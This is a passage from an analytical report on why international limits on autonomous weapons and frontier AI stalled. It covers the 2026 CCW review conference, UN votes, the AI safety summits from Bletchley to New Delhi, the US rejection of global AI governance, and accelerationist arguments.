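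The group adopted its report by consensus that night. The agreed elements describe what an autonomous weapon is, affirm that humanitarian law applies, require "control and human judgment" in the use of these weapons, and list measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. At a preparatory meeting the following week, in den Bosch called the result "monumental" and said that every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

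Austria was less pleased. Its delegate told the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. He didn't name the delegations, but his account matches what the diplomats told Le Poidevin. This is fairly good evidence that objectors weakened the text, although Austria wanted a treaty and so had a reason to stress what it had lost.

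The objectors didn't win everything. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, in den Bosch explains the paragraph that describes autonomous weapons, which is based on what a system "is capable of" doing. The group had rejected proposals to base the description on a system's intended purpose or primary function. Under those proposals, a government could have argued that a weapon with a fully autonomous mode fell outside the description because its designers meant it for something else. Under the capability wording, a government could still argue about what the rules require of such a weapon, but it would have more trouble denying that the weapon is autonomous.

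At the same session Turkey agreed to join the consensus but tried to limit in advance how the text could be used. It said it would read "must" as referring to obligations that each state already has, and would not read "control and human judgment" as a new legal standard. It also insisted that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. The parties had still not finished, so the chair asked them to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and to return in the evening.

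The report recommended to the November conference that the parties endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how to continue the work. It therefore left the dispute over a treaty to the Review Conference.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference was due to meet from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it launch negotiations. Campaigners wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also called for negotiations on a new protocol in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

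In September, Russia had said that the CCW was the best place to discuss autonomous weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction, and that it wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". At the conference it mostly fought over procedure. It objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, so the other delegations carried on informally.

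Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, written before the conference closed, adds that on the Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, some to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. Arguing over unrelated passages on the second-to-last day of a five-day meeting is hard to explain as an attempt to improve the rules on autonomous weapons, though Russia may have had its own reasons to object to the EU, given the war in Ukraine. It resembles the procedural antipreneurship that Bower and Lantis found in the space weapons talks, and its effects went beyond autonomous weapons. Anews reports that procedural disputes stopped the parties from formally reviewing the convention at all.

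The United States instead proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, Stanciuc writes, citing NPR. That would have continued the discussion but ruled out a treaty for the time being. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a hybrid document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Opposition therefore extended beyond two great powers, though few of these governments seem to have been as uncompromising as Russia.

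Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will work through 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form. A binding protocol remains an option, although the decision doesn't mention a legally binding instrument, according to Politico.

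Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", and in a second report by Anews the conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thoni, used the same words. They had grounds for saying so, because the 2023 mandate covered elements of an instrument and the new one covers the instrument itself. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and said they had missed an opportunity. The assessments differ mainly because Nakamitsu considered the result in light of a decade of talks and the possibility of a treaty, which she said was still open, while the ICRC compared it with the proposal on the table. The ICRC's comparison is the relevant one under the definition of blunting used so far, and it shows that the proposal lost its negotiating mandate and at least two years.

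The outcome was nevertheless a compromise. Campaigners wanted one year, the United States wanted five, and the parties settled on two. The United States also wanted optional guidelines, but the legal form is still undecided. Russia wanted a forum for discussion and got a group that has to produce a text. If objectors could dictate results under a consensus rule, the supporters would probably have got less. They may have got this much partly because a complete failure in Geneva would have encouraged them to take the subject to the General Assembly, and Russia had said it didn't want another forum.

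The conference also offers unusually direct evidence of how resistance weakened a proposal. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours, and a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they did so because they feared leaving with nothing. This is one person's account, from the disappointed side, but the fear was reasonable because the mandate was expiring.

### General Assembly votes and the number of treaty supporters

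The UN General Assembly also discusses autonomous weapons, but it decides by majority vote. Resolutions go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes every UN member, and then to the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee, in favour | Full Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Voting against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
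| 2024 | 161 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | — | — |

The 2026 figure, which the ICRC cited after the Geneva conference, covers only the committee's votes in favour. Support has stayed at a similar level, but the United States joined the opponents in 2025. That fits the hardening of the American position that Le Poidevin's sources described the following year.

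Russia lost every time under majority voting, but under consensus it could block a negotiating mandate alone. This shows how much the forum matters to the result, but it exaggerates the difference in what each body can do, because a General Assembly resolution on disarmament is a recommendation. The 2023 text asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 text set up consultations in New York. A government could vote for either without accepting any limit on its weapons. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey didn't vote against any of the resolutions from 2023 to 2025, yet all four appear on the EU diplomats' list of states that resisted binding rules.

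This partly explains why counts of treaty supporters vary so much. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign coalition, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. In November, according to Anews, the coalition counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site that cites the Guardian, put the number at over 100. The 163 votes in the First Committee are higher still.

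These numbers measure different things. A government might vote for negotiating "an instrument" and still want it to be voluntary, or might want a treaty but dislike the draft that the expert group was preparing. The counts also cover different groups of countries, since the UN has 193 members and the CCW has 128 parties. Some of the rise between August and November may have come from governments that changed their minds or spoke up for the first time. The August count is the strictest of the three because it includes only support for a particular text, and its 66 parties are just over half of the CCW's membership. The counts therefore don't show that 163 states wanted a treaty and one or two stopped them, though even on the strictest count a majority was ready to negotiate.

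### A thesis on treaty opponents

The thesis *Antipreneurial behavior in conflict over norms* applies the concept of antipreneurship to states that oppose a preventive ban on autonomous weapons. It is a case study that draws on documents related to the CCW's meetings on the subject, which began in 2014. It uses content analysis, in which a researcher sorts passages by what they argue or propose.

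The thesis finds that antipreneurs block formal negotiations and argue that legal reviews of new weapons are enough regulation. They also try to present AI as a help in complying with humanitarian law. According to the thesis, these tactics have put supporters of a ban on the defensive and lastingly undermined their demand. The thesis treats some states separately because they behaved too ambivalently to fit either role.

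The later record fits the description well. In September 2026 Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applied, that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could reduce the harm of war, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. However, the finding about blocking is a little circular, because states selected for opposing a ban can be expected to oppose negotiations on one. The findings about how they resist are more useful.

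The claim that resistance undermined the demand for a ban is harder to support from documents alone. Campaigners did change their demand. By 2026 Stop Killer Robots wanted to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Campaigners may have retreated under pressure, or they may have found a better proposal, since a single rule for missile defences and machines that hunt individual people would be hard to defend. The number of governments that want binding rules also seems to have grown, which would be surprising if resistance had weakened the demand.

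### Does existing law suffice?

The opponents' legal argument is worth considering separately from their motives. Humanitarian law already requires attackers, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also obliges its parties to review the legality of new weapons before using them. Opponents therefore argue that an autonomous weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians is already unlawful to use where civilians are present, and that a new treaty would only risk banning systems that might be more accurate than a frightened conscript.

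Opponents can add that human control takes different forms in different weapons. An operator might approve every target a drone strikes but only set the limits within which a ship's defences fire at incoming missiles. A single standard could be too loose for the drone or unworkable for the ship. This is a reasonable argument for detailed guidelines, and perhaps against a hastily written treaty.

The ICRC replies that users of autonomous weapons are unlikely to know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. Proportionality judgments depend on those facts. If a commander can't make the judgment before launch and the machine can't make it afterwards, the law applies but nobody can follow it. Whether this happens depends on the weapon. A system that attacks only radar stations in an empty desert for ten minutes leaves far less uncertain than one that searches a city for a week.

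Legal reviews have a related weakness, because states review their own weapons and outsiders rarely see the results. Two governments could examine similar systems and reach opposite conclusions, which is why Austria warned of "a myriad of national approaches". Turkey said that it isn't a party to Additional Protocol I and would conduct reviews only as its own obligations require. Retraining or updating a system after its review may also change how it behaves.

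The CCW's history is awkward for the opponents' argument that the general rules of humanitarian law make specific ones unnecessary. Those rules already applied to blinding lasers when the parties banned them in a 1995 protocol, and the CCW would have little reason to exist if general rules were enough. But the parties agreed to that ban partly because few armed forces were counting on blinding lasers, whereas many are counting on autonomy.

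The opponents are right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, and they have a fair case against a single rigid standard. They are less convincing when they conclude that no new rule could help. Russia takes that position, which makes it an antipreneur by the tests of the previous section. France, which would accept some binding provisions, is closer to a creative resister. The United States is harder to classify because its guidelines could be a real change or a way to avoid one.

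### Deployment and voluntary declarations

Norms can also change without a formal agreement in Geneva. Bode and Huelss argue that besides "fundamental" norms, such as the protection of civilians, there are "procedural" norms, which are standards for doing something properly that emerge as people develop and use a technology. For example, naval crews might get used to supervising a missile defence system that gives them a few seconds to cancel an attack. After some years, officers, engineers and lawyers may come to regard a few seconds as adequate human control. A treaty that requires "control and human judgment" could then endorse the practice its sponsors hoped to restrict.

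Turkey's statement shows how this could happen. Turkey said the text should not be read as requiring constant direct control over a weapon in every phase of its use. Many supporters of a treaty would probably accept that, but how much control is enough would still have to be settled in practice.

Stanciuc notes that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. Activists say that armed drones able to strike without human control have already appeared in some conflicts, though not yet on a wide scale. Bower and Lantis would count such acts as antipreneurship only if a government publicly connected them to its opposition to a treaty. On Bode and Huelss's account, a deployment can change what counts as normal without anyone intending to oppose a treaty, even if the officers involved are unaware of the CCW.

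But their account is hard to test, because it is often unclear from public information how far a human was involved in a particular attack. To confirm the theory, researchers would need to show that operators' habits changed first and that governments' understanding of adequate control followed. Using a weapon may also make people less willing to accept it, for example if it is filmed hitting the wrong target.

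Voluntary declarations could be another way to shape the norm. In February 2023 the US launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and more than fifty states later endorsed it. Its recommended measures include conducting legal reviews, training personnel and keeping the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways, but it doesn't prohibit any weapon.

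The declaration would be a defensive concession if its purpose was to prevent a treaty. The American proposal of November 2026 fits that description better. The United States offered optional guidelines just when the parties had to decide on binding negotiations, and the five-year timetable would have postponed that decision. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, including many that no one has proposed to ban, so it probably had other purposes.

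The US has not backed every voluntary text. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed a voluntary declaration on military AI, but the US and China did not. If the US used voluntary texts mainly to oppose treaties, signing another would have been easy. The record so far fits two explanations. The US may offer voluntary texts only when a binding rule is close, or the Trump administration may dislike international declarations in general and tolerate nothing stronger than optional guidelines.

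### Rival explanations for the missing treaty

The campaign's own strategy, rather than resistance from antipreneurs, may explain its difficulties. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared it with the campaigns against blinding lasers, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. They argued that activists had copied a successful method without fitting it to a different problem. Mines are objects that a treaty can name, and they had visible victims, whereas autonomy is a function that engineers can add to many kinds of weapon, and it had hardly any victims when the campaign started. Rosert and Sauer recommended changing the forum, the message and the design of the rule. They favoured a positive duty to keep humans in control rather than a ban on a category of weapon. They also thought that arguments about human dignity would last longer than claims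 that machines can't distinguish civilians, because machines may improve.

The talks now match much of this advice. The expert group's text describes autonomous weapons by what they can do and requires human control and judgment. The campaign wants to regulate many systems and prohibit only some. The parties still didn't agree to negotiate a treaty, which suggests that a badly designed demand was not the main obstacle by 2026, although it may have delayed the campaign by several years before then. The advice about the forum remains largely untested, since the sponsors brought their proposal to the CCW again.

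Another criticism is that campaigners "over-securitised" the subject. In international relations, to securitise an issue is to present it as a threat too grave for normal politics to deal with. Governments may then hand it to their defence ministries, which focus on winning an arms race rather than preventing one. Campaigners do use such language. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) refers to warnings of an "Oppenheimer moment", and a Human Rights Watch official spoke of "existential dangers" in the statement several groups issued before the conference.

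There is little evidence that this language did damage. Three of the five opponents that Wareham named in 2018 (Israel, South Korea and the United States) were on the EU diplomats' list in 2026, and Russia was still the most active objector. Anyone who blames the rhetoric would have to show that some of these governments were more open to a treaty before it escalated. The US did become more hostile after 2024, but it also changed presidents. Defence ministries had many other reasons to care about autonomous weapons, above all the use of drones in Ukraine. The expert group spent most of its time on definitions, humanitarian law and human control, so the alarm elsewhere didn't prevent it from having a fairly sober discussion.

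The strongest rival explanation is that the great powers want these weapons and would defeat a treaty in any forum. Earlier treaties support part of it. In 1996 the CCW agreed only to modest limits on anti-personnel mines. Dissatisfied governments then left for a separate process and produced the Ottawa Treaty a year later. Bloomfield observed in 2015 that the powers outside that treaty mostly complied with it, but the restraint it had encouraged among them weakened once a large war made mines useful again. Russia has since used anti-personnel mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States approved transfers of them to Ukraine. In 2017, 122 states at a conference set up by the General Assembly voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Great-power opposition didn't prevent either treaty, but it did determine which states were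 bound.

Russia and the US objected to a negotiating mandate because of their own interests, and the consensus rule allowed their objections to block it even though most parties seem to have wanted it. Without the rule, there might well be negotiations by now, and eventually a treaty without the main producers of the weapons.

How much such a treaty would achieve depends on how much armed forces think they need the weapons. Many could give up mines without much military loss, and public disgust made mines embarrassing to use. If generals decide they can't win without autonomy, a treaty their governments never joined will probably not restrain them. But autonomous weapons differ a great deal, and some governments might give up machines that hunt individual people while keeping autonomous missile defences.

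Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots named the General Assembly as a possible forum for negotiations if the CCW failed to agree. The new mandate makes moving negotiations there harder to justify until 2028, because a government that prefers to wait can say that the experts are already working on an instrument.

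## Summit declarations and UN votes on AI safety

Governments have discussed the safety of civilian AI mainly at four summits, at Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026), and more recently at the United Nations. At each summit, the host drafts a voluntary declaration, other governments ask for changes, and each then decides whether to sign. Unlike in the Geneva weapons talks, no government has a formal veto, so one that dislikes the text can only press for softer wording or decline to sign.

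### The four declarations

| Summit | On catastrophic risk | Commitments | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Study the risks, keep talking and meet again in 2024 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | None of the countries present |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers described "severe risks", such as help with making biological weapons | Launch a network of safety institutes and work on risk thresholds | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China |
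| Paris, February 2025 | No mention | Broad priorities, such as access, jobs and sustainability | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union at first, including China | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | A general call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Nothing concrete, only voluntary initiatives | 86 countries and two international organisations at first; the US, the UK and China all signed | No major AI power |

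The Bletchley summit came closest to a common position on catastrophe. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported that the countries had agreed that AI poses "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* was more careful, attributing the danger to the most capable models and describing it as potential. It also gave developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, and encouraged them to be open about their plans for limiting harmful capabilities. That responsibility is a norm in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, although compliance was voluntary.

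The Seoul summit produced more specific commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten governments and the EU agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement the next day. Sixteen companies also promised to set risk thresholds for their models and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

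In Paris the signatories praised the first two summits and took note of the promises made there, but added no safety commitments of their own. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* lists their priorities, which included avoiding market concentration, improving the future of work and making AI sustainable. Safety appeared as one adjective in a list, next to "inclusive" and "ethical". In New Delhi a year later, governments called secure and trustworthy AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits", according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). They now valued safety mainly because it would help people adopt the technology.

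This is a weakened text by the definition of blunting used so far. The practical loss was fairly small, because the governments at Bletchley had promised little beyond research and another meeting. Some of the work they started has continued, including an international scientific report on AI safety. But the later declarations dropped a shared statement about catastrophic harm that campaigners could have cited in negotiations over stronger rules.

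The documents show that the wording and the signatories changed, but not why. The number of signatories grew from 28 at Bletchley to 86 at New Delhi, and a text that more governments must accept will usually be blander. Each host also chose its own theme. To separate these causes from deliberate resistance, a researcher would need the successive drafts and the names of the governments that asked for each change. Diplomats and UN transcripts have supplied some of this information for the weapons talks, but the public record of the summits is much thinner.

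### Vance's speech in Paris

JD Vance opened his speech at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, his first foreign address as US vice president, by saying "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety." He said he would talk about "AI opportunity" instead. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes the passage with approval. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) describes Vance's vision as putting innovation above regulation and international accords.

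Vance said that safety concerns would not all be dropped, but changing the summit's subject from safety to opportunity changed who had to justify their position. At a summit about safety, a government that opposes a testing rule has to explain why the tests are unnecessary, whereas at one about opportunity, the rule's sponsor has to explain why the tests are worth the delay.

He then presented regulation as the main danger, which gave the Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) its headline. Vance complained that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which the US "cannot and will not accept", according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. His examples were mostly European laws on online content and data protection, which have little to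 do with catastrophic risk. Such laws do impose costs on companies, and probably burden small ones most. But the Paris statement was voluntary, so his argument doesn't explain why the US couldn't sign it, unless American officials feared it would lead to binding rules.

Vance also suggested that when a very large company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. The question is reasonable, because an established company can afford lawyers and auditors that a start-up can't, and it may welcome a rule that keeps competitors out. But a company's motives don't determine whether its models are dangerous. The same question also applies to companies that ask for less regulation, but Vance didn't raise it about them.

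Vance's last main theme was national leadership. The US "is the leader in AI, and our administration plans to keep it that way", he said, in a passage reproduced in the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*. On this view, a shared limit on development looks like a concession by the US. The argument makes sense for Washington, but less for most of the governments in the audience, which had no particular reason to want the US to stay ahead. Vance offered them partnership with the US, which his colleagues later turned into an export programme.

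The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, declared the same day that Vance had "reset the global dialogue", though it was too early to know whether he had.

### The American and British refusals

The US and the UK both declined to sign the Paris declaration for nearly opposite stated reasons, though news reports grouped them together. Vance thought governments were about to govern AI too much. A British government spokesperson said the declaration offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal well enough with national security. Britain said it agreed with much of the text, and it signed other agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

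Britain may just not have wanted to oppose Washington and looked for a respectable reason. A few days after the summit, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits its stated concern with national security but also brought its wording closer to that of the US.

Britain's later conduct gives some support to its stated reason for not signing, that the declaration lacked practical clarity. When the UN General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the British representative urged the experts to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Britain accepted the panel and was again asking for practical clarity. Refusing to sign one vague declaration doesn't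 make Britain a norm antipreneur, because it might have signed a more demanding one.

### What the French hosts had already changed

France had moved the summit away from safety before Vance arrived. It chose the title "AI Action Summit" in 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election. *Vice President Vance Attends AI Action Summit* (University of Arizona, 2025) lists the central themes as innovation, investment, environmental sustainability and access, and describes Vance as endorsing President Emmanuel Macron's emphasis on opportunity. The Associated Press reported that the organisers hoped to boost investment in European AI. Macron advertised French nuclear power to companies that need electricity for data centres, with the slogan "plug, baby, plug".

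The speech can't be why the Paris statement leaves out catastrophic risk. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all EU member states had approved the statement by the evening of 6 February, five days before the speech. The version the Council circulated the next day differed only by a minor change to its title.

American pressure might still have done so earlier. The Trump administration took office three weeks before the summit, and French diplomats may have left out anything that would put it off. But if France had mainly wanted to please that administration, it is unlikely to have called the text a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, later dismissed climate and equity as "ideological, risk-focused obsessions".

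A simpler explanation is that France wanted a larger AI industry and used its turn as host to attract one, while India, which co-chaired the summit, wanted AI to serve development. Both could prefer another subject without opposing safety rules. Vance, who spoke at the summit, made the change more confrontational by stating American opposition explicitly. He may have had more influence on later events than on the summit itself.

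### New Delhi and the case for development

The New Delhi summit in February 2026 completed the change of emphasis. TIME reported that the summit, like the one in Paris, was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for the host as a diplomatic meeting. Companies' new "frontier AI commitments" did not overtly mention what earlier summits had tried to coordinate.

This time the US signed, joining 91 countries and international organisations, including every G7 member, according to Brookings. That same month it had refused to endorse a voluntary declaration on military AI in A Coruña. The US evidently doesn't reject all international declarations, since it accepted one that committed it to nothing and placed the benefits of AI at the centre.

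The speech that accompanied the signature was less accommodating. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) credited Vance with trying to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" and welcomed the summits' new titles, but he worried that the change was mostly cosmetic. He complained that the UN's dialogue on AI kept up "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had abandoned for decades, and said that the US would "totally reject global governance of AI". He accepted some regulation at home, as long as it dealt with particular uses and sectors.

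He also made an argument that Vance had not developed, that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries from full participation". He offered those countries finance for buying American AI, help for their own technology companies, and a version of the Peace Corps that would send technical volunteers. These offers go beyond defending the status quo and, on Clifford Bob's account of rival networks, form a competing programme. They also promote American companies' sales.

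Whatever its motive, the argument has some force, because a health ministry that can't get a usable translation of medical advice has a more immediate problem than a rogue superintelligence. Optimism about the summit was not confined to Washington. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) praised New Delhi for turning from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who does want global governance, has warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" in a speech on the United Nations website. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but adoption in developing countries lags, and developers train current models for only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 or more languages.

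The UN's consultations before its 2026 dialogue also suggest that the turn to development reflected what many governments wanted. They drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports. Submissions were voluntary, so the ranking is not based on a representative sample.

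The critics exaggerate how far the early summits neglected development. The first paragraph of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) already welcomed cooperation on "inclusive economic growth, sustainable development and innovation". The more serious fault was that so few countries took part. Some investments also serve both access and safety, so countries need not choose between them. Most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A country that trained its own evaluators could have them help choose a reliable model for its hospitals and look for dangerous capabilities.

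The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, joined China in asking for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would include them fairly. Like Kratsios, these countries considered access important, but they sought it through global governance and did not conclude that such governance was holding them back.

### The UN panel and the global dialogue

In September 2024, a UN advisory group recommended a scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and governments committed to both in the Global Digital Compact. Spain and Costa Rica then led months of negotiations over the details. On 26 August 2025, the General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue by consensus in resolution 79/325.

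The US could easily have forced a vote but did not. At the same meeting, it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records both decisions.

American opposition became explicit within a month. At a Security Council debate on 24 September, Kratsios said that the US would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also called existential risk an "ideological fixation". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the US was alone in pushing back and missed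 the launch of the dialogue the next day. Microsoft and Meta attended the launch.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts, and this time the US requested a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2. Only Paraguay joined the US in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. American allies in Europe voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to Newsday.

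The vote was more lopsided than any of the General Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons, but 72 of the UN's 193 members took no part in it. It also decided less than one might infer from the margin, because governments were only appointing people to summarise research.

The panel published a preliminary report in July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Catastrophic risk had been dropped from the Paris declaration, and it now returned to an official international document as a finding by experts, not a position of governments. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations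 because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

Delegations from 163 countries came to the first full dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The US sent an adviser from Kratsios's office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. Guterres proposed a pledge on child safety and called for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030.

The main product was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw "emerging convergence": AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, protecting human rights and especially children, and the need for governments and others to cooperate. None of the four is a limit on frontier AI, and a co-chairs' summary doesn't commit the governments that attended.

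The US is not to blame for all of this, because governments had designed the dialogue as a place to talk, and many of them cared most about capacity. The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and Tanner and colleagues note that the General Assembly has given the dialogue no mandate to meet after that.

### Outvoted but outside the norm

A government that objects can't stop a General Assembly majority from creating a panel, because the UN can appoint experts and hire a conference hall without its help. But limits on frontier AI work only if developers follow them or a government makes them do so. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state "critical" if a norm can't achieve its purpose without it. By that standard, the US is the most critical state in AI. The UN panel found that the US has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China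 has about 15 percent.

If every country except the US adopted a strict limit on training within its borders, the limit would cover only about a quarter of that computing power, and more than half of that quarter would be Chinese. China might then refuse to be bound while its main rival was free, which would reduce the coverage to about a tenth. For much the same reason, CSIS concluded after the dialogue's launch in September 2025 that American rejection "substantially reduces the dialogue's near-term relevance", although no other country had joined the US in pushing back. Axios (2025) similarly warned that the US might not join any global agreement on dealing with future disasters.

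A share of computing power is only a rough measure of control, however. American companies want to sell abroad, so a large market such as the EU can require tests or reports from them even if the US government objects. American states can also pass their own laws. A company can follow an international standard voluntarily, perhaps to reassure customers, but it is free to stop.

The US has also offered other governments an alternative forum. In June 2026 it and 34 other nations signed a statement on "AI Opportunity" at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI. China has its own project, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July. El Salvador and Costa Rica, which had both helped to lead the UN process, joined Pax Silica at the June summit, so governments evidently don't treat these forums as mutually exclusive.

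Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants said that many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to the most advanced American models. A government with that worry risks little by voting against the US over a scientific panel, but it would risk more by backing a binding limit that Washington opposed.

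## How opponents describe limits on AI

Opponents of AI limits usually argue that the proposed limit would cause a harm of its own, such as a lost race with China or a medical treatment that arrives too late. Few say they would accept a catastrophe. The same few arguments, some much better than others, recur in manifestos, company filings and officials' speeches.

### Accelerationism from Twitter to the White House

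Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began around 2022 among pseudonymous writers on Twitter. The name plays on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funded much of the early work on AI risk. Forbes later identified the best-known e/acc writer, who called himself Beff Jezos, as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. He and his co-writers described life and civilisation as physical processes that capture energy and grow, and concluded that people should speed up technology. But even if civilisations do tend to grow, it doesn't follow that people should help them grow faster.

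The investor Marc Andreessen brought similar ideas to a larger audience with two essays in 2023, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas that Andreessen blames for demoralising society, and names Beff Jezos as one of the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. His inclusion is good evidence that the subculture reached at least one powerful investor. But the saints also include Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek, and Andreessen could have reached most of his conclusions from them alone.

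In 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, published a "little tech agenda", which presents start-ups as the main victims of regulation. Legislators can defend small businesses much more easily than a theory about energy. After the election that year, Sriram Krishnan, a partner at their firm, became a White House adviser on AI, and another investor, David Sacks, became the president's lead adviser on the subject. In August 2025 Sacks wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no single model had pulled far ahead of the others by improving itself. This is a fair objection to the scenario in which one model does so, but it doesn't address the risk that someone will misuse one of many comparably capable models.

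The documents don't show that accelerationists changed government policy. Officials had older sources for the same language. The R Street Institute praised Vance's Paris speech for its vision of "permissionless innovation", a phrase that free-market writers used years before e/acc existed. The race with China is also an older theme. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that Mark Zuckerberg prepared to tell the Senate in 2018 that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Tracing a policy to an essay would require drafts, emails or the recollections of the people who wrote the policy.

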